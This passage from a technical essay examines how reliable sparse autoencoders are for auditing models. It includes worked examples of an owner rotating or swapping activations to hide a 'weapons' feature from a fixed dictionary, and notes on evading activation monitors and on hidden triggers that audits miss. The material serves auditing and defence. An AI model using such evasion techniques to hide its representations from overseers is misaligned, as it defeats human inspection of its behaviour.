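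The output is the same for every text. But the old latent still measures activity along the direction (1, 0), so its value falls to 0. An auditor relying on it would think that the model no longer represented weapons.

The edit is detectable from the squared reconstruction error, which rises from 0 to 9 because the old dictionary reconstructs (0, 3) as (0, 0). A dictionary trained on the edited model would learn the direction (0, 1) and recover the feature with its original value of 3.

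The alarm fails if the old dictionary also covers the new direction. Suppose it has a second latent, labelled "weather", with direction (0, 1). The owner swaps the two coordinates of the activations instead of rotating them, and does the same to the later weights, which become (1, 2). The text about weapons now has the activation (0, 3), which the weather latent reconstructs perfectly.

| Dictionary | Model | "Weapons" latent | Second latent | Squared error |
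|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, one latent | Original | 3 | – | 0 |
| Old, one latent | Rotated | 0 | – | 9 |
| Old, two latents | Coordinates swapped | 0 | 3 ("weather") | 0 |
| Retrained on the edited model | Rotated | 3, once relabelled | – | 0 |

In a large dictionary, swapping two directions would also disturb other latents that overlap with them, so the error would probably rise slightly. The auditor could catch the swap more reliably by checking the labels on new text, because the weather latent would now activate on passages about weapons.

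Training a new dictionary avoids the false labels but makes the edit hard to detect. If 58% or 70% of latents have no match when only the seed changes, finding new latents after a suspected edit is weak evidence that the model was edited. The auditor would first have to train several dictionaries on the original model to learn how much they normally differ, and she may not have that model.

Gradient Slingshots is a milder edit than the rotation, and a dictionary trained before the edit would probably still reconstruct the layer's activations on real images well. But Bareeva and colleagues say the edit's effect on the model's internal representations needs more comprehensive analysis. Research on evading monitors that read a model's activations suggests that an owner could also train a model to hide a feature from a known, fixed dictionary.

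The retrained dictionary has an advantage over a gradient map or a feature visualization of the same edited model because it learns from the activations that the model uses to produce its outputs on natural text. To hide a feature from every new dictionary, an owner would have to stop the model from representing it as a sparse direction while keeping the behaviour that depends on it. Neither the rotation nor the image edits do this.

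### Dictionaries for networks that never learned

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network with a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. All the weights in these copies were random, except in one type that kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

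The scoring used a language model to label 100 latents from each dictionary. The language model then used each label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that used a new random vector for each token occurrence scored close to chance. Trained and random networks differed more for the smallest model, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

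Even a random network preserves much of the information in its input. If the token "cat" always enters as the same vector, it produces a recognizable pattern in the activations, which a latent can learn. The label "the word cat" would then be accurate and score well, although the network has learned nothing about cats.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't grow with depth. The latents therefore differed between trained and random models, even where their scores did not.

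Heap and colleagues' result is less damaging than a failed saliency test. Guided backpropagation produced the same explanation for a trained and a random network, whereas Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for every network and compared how well the labels scored. Their experiment shows that a high label score doesn't prove that a latent reflects something the model learned. They explicitly don't rule out that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones.

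A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* summarises social media posts in which Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers reportedly accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues mention a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, and suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the text.

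### Random parts in the dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, they froze the decoder, which holds the dictionary directions, at random values. In another, they froze the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent activates, at random values. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B, where sparsity is the number of latents active at a time.

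| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, sparsity 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label accuracy (BatchTopK, sparsity 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (BatchTopK, sparsity 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK, sparsity 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

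BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The last test replaces latent values at one token with those from another. For example, the aim might be to change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its output for the language Parisians speak remains French.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four tests. That holds mostly for the soft-frozen decoder, whose random starting directions can still change substantially during training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can make a latent's similarity to a useful direction about thirty times higher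 than chance would. The encoder could also learn when the latent should activate, which is what a label describes.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that were more than 70% accurate. However, trained and random autoencoders performed almost equally well at detecting a concept with a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

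They also tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real models resemble this setup, a dictionary would be most likely to miss rare concepts, including dangerous ones. However, the artificial directions activated independently of one another, unlike concepts in text.

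The tests also add some uncertainty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of SAE tests repeatedly on the same dictionary and found that label scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the comparison to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained and soft-frozen dictionaries is only slightly larger, at 0.02, and it comes from single runs.

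### Checking the reconstruction and intervening on latents

SAEs allow two checks that CAVs and feature visualizations don't. An auditor can measure how much of the activations a dictionary accounts for, which exposed the edit in the rotation example. She can also change a latent and see how the model's output changes, which would reveal what the penguin latent does in the weapon detector.

The usual reconstruction score can hide large errors when massive activations are present. If PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, then

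$$\text{total unexplained} = (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained outside PC1}$$

If PC1 holds 99% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), a dictionary that explains PC1 fully but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.67% of the total. Delisle and Tan measured a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

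This weakens the alarm in the rotation example. Suppose an owner edited the Qwen model so that the old dictionary reconstructed everything outside PC1 no better than a constant guess. By Delisle and Tan's figures, the total score would fall only from 99.96% to about 99.89%, which an auditor could easily overlook. She should measure the error outside PC1 separately, both on average and on the texts she cares about.

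Interventions can mislead as well. In GPT-2, removing a single latent can raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 17%. Much of the harm seems to come from an error introduced by the intervention rather than from the loss of a concept. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside PC1, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. In the earlier example, this corresponds to turning (6, 0, 0) into (6, −4, 0), where the uncancelled −4 is the error.

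Chanin found a related problem in two benchmarks that remove latents and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When the benchmarks removed 500 latents at a time, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. These benchmarks score many latents together. Removing one latent and checking for a specific effect, such as a change in how the classifier labels rifles, is more informative, especially if removing other latents of similar strength doesn't have that effect.

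Both checks also depend on the inputs the auditor chooses. Natural text protects her from the off-distribution tricks that falsified saliency maps and visualizations, but it covers only what the corpus contains. If a model behaves badly only after a phrase that never occurs in her text, training would not have pushed the dictionary to learn a latent for that phrase. The reconstruction error would look normal, and she would have no active latent to switch off.
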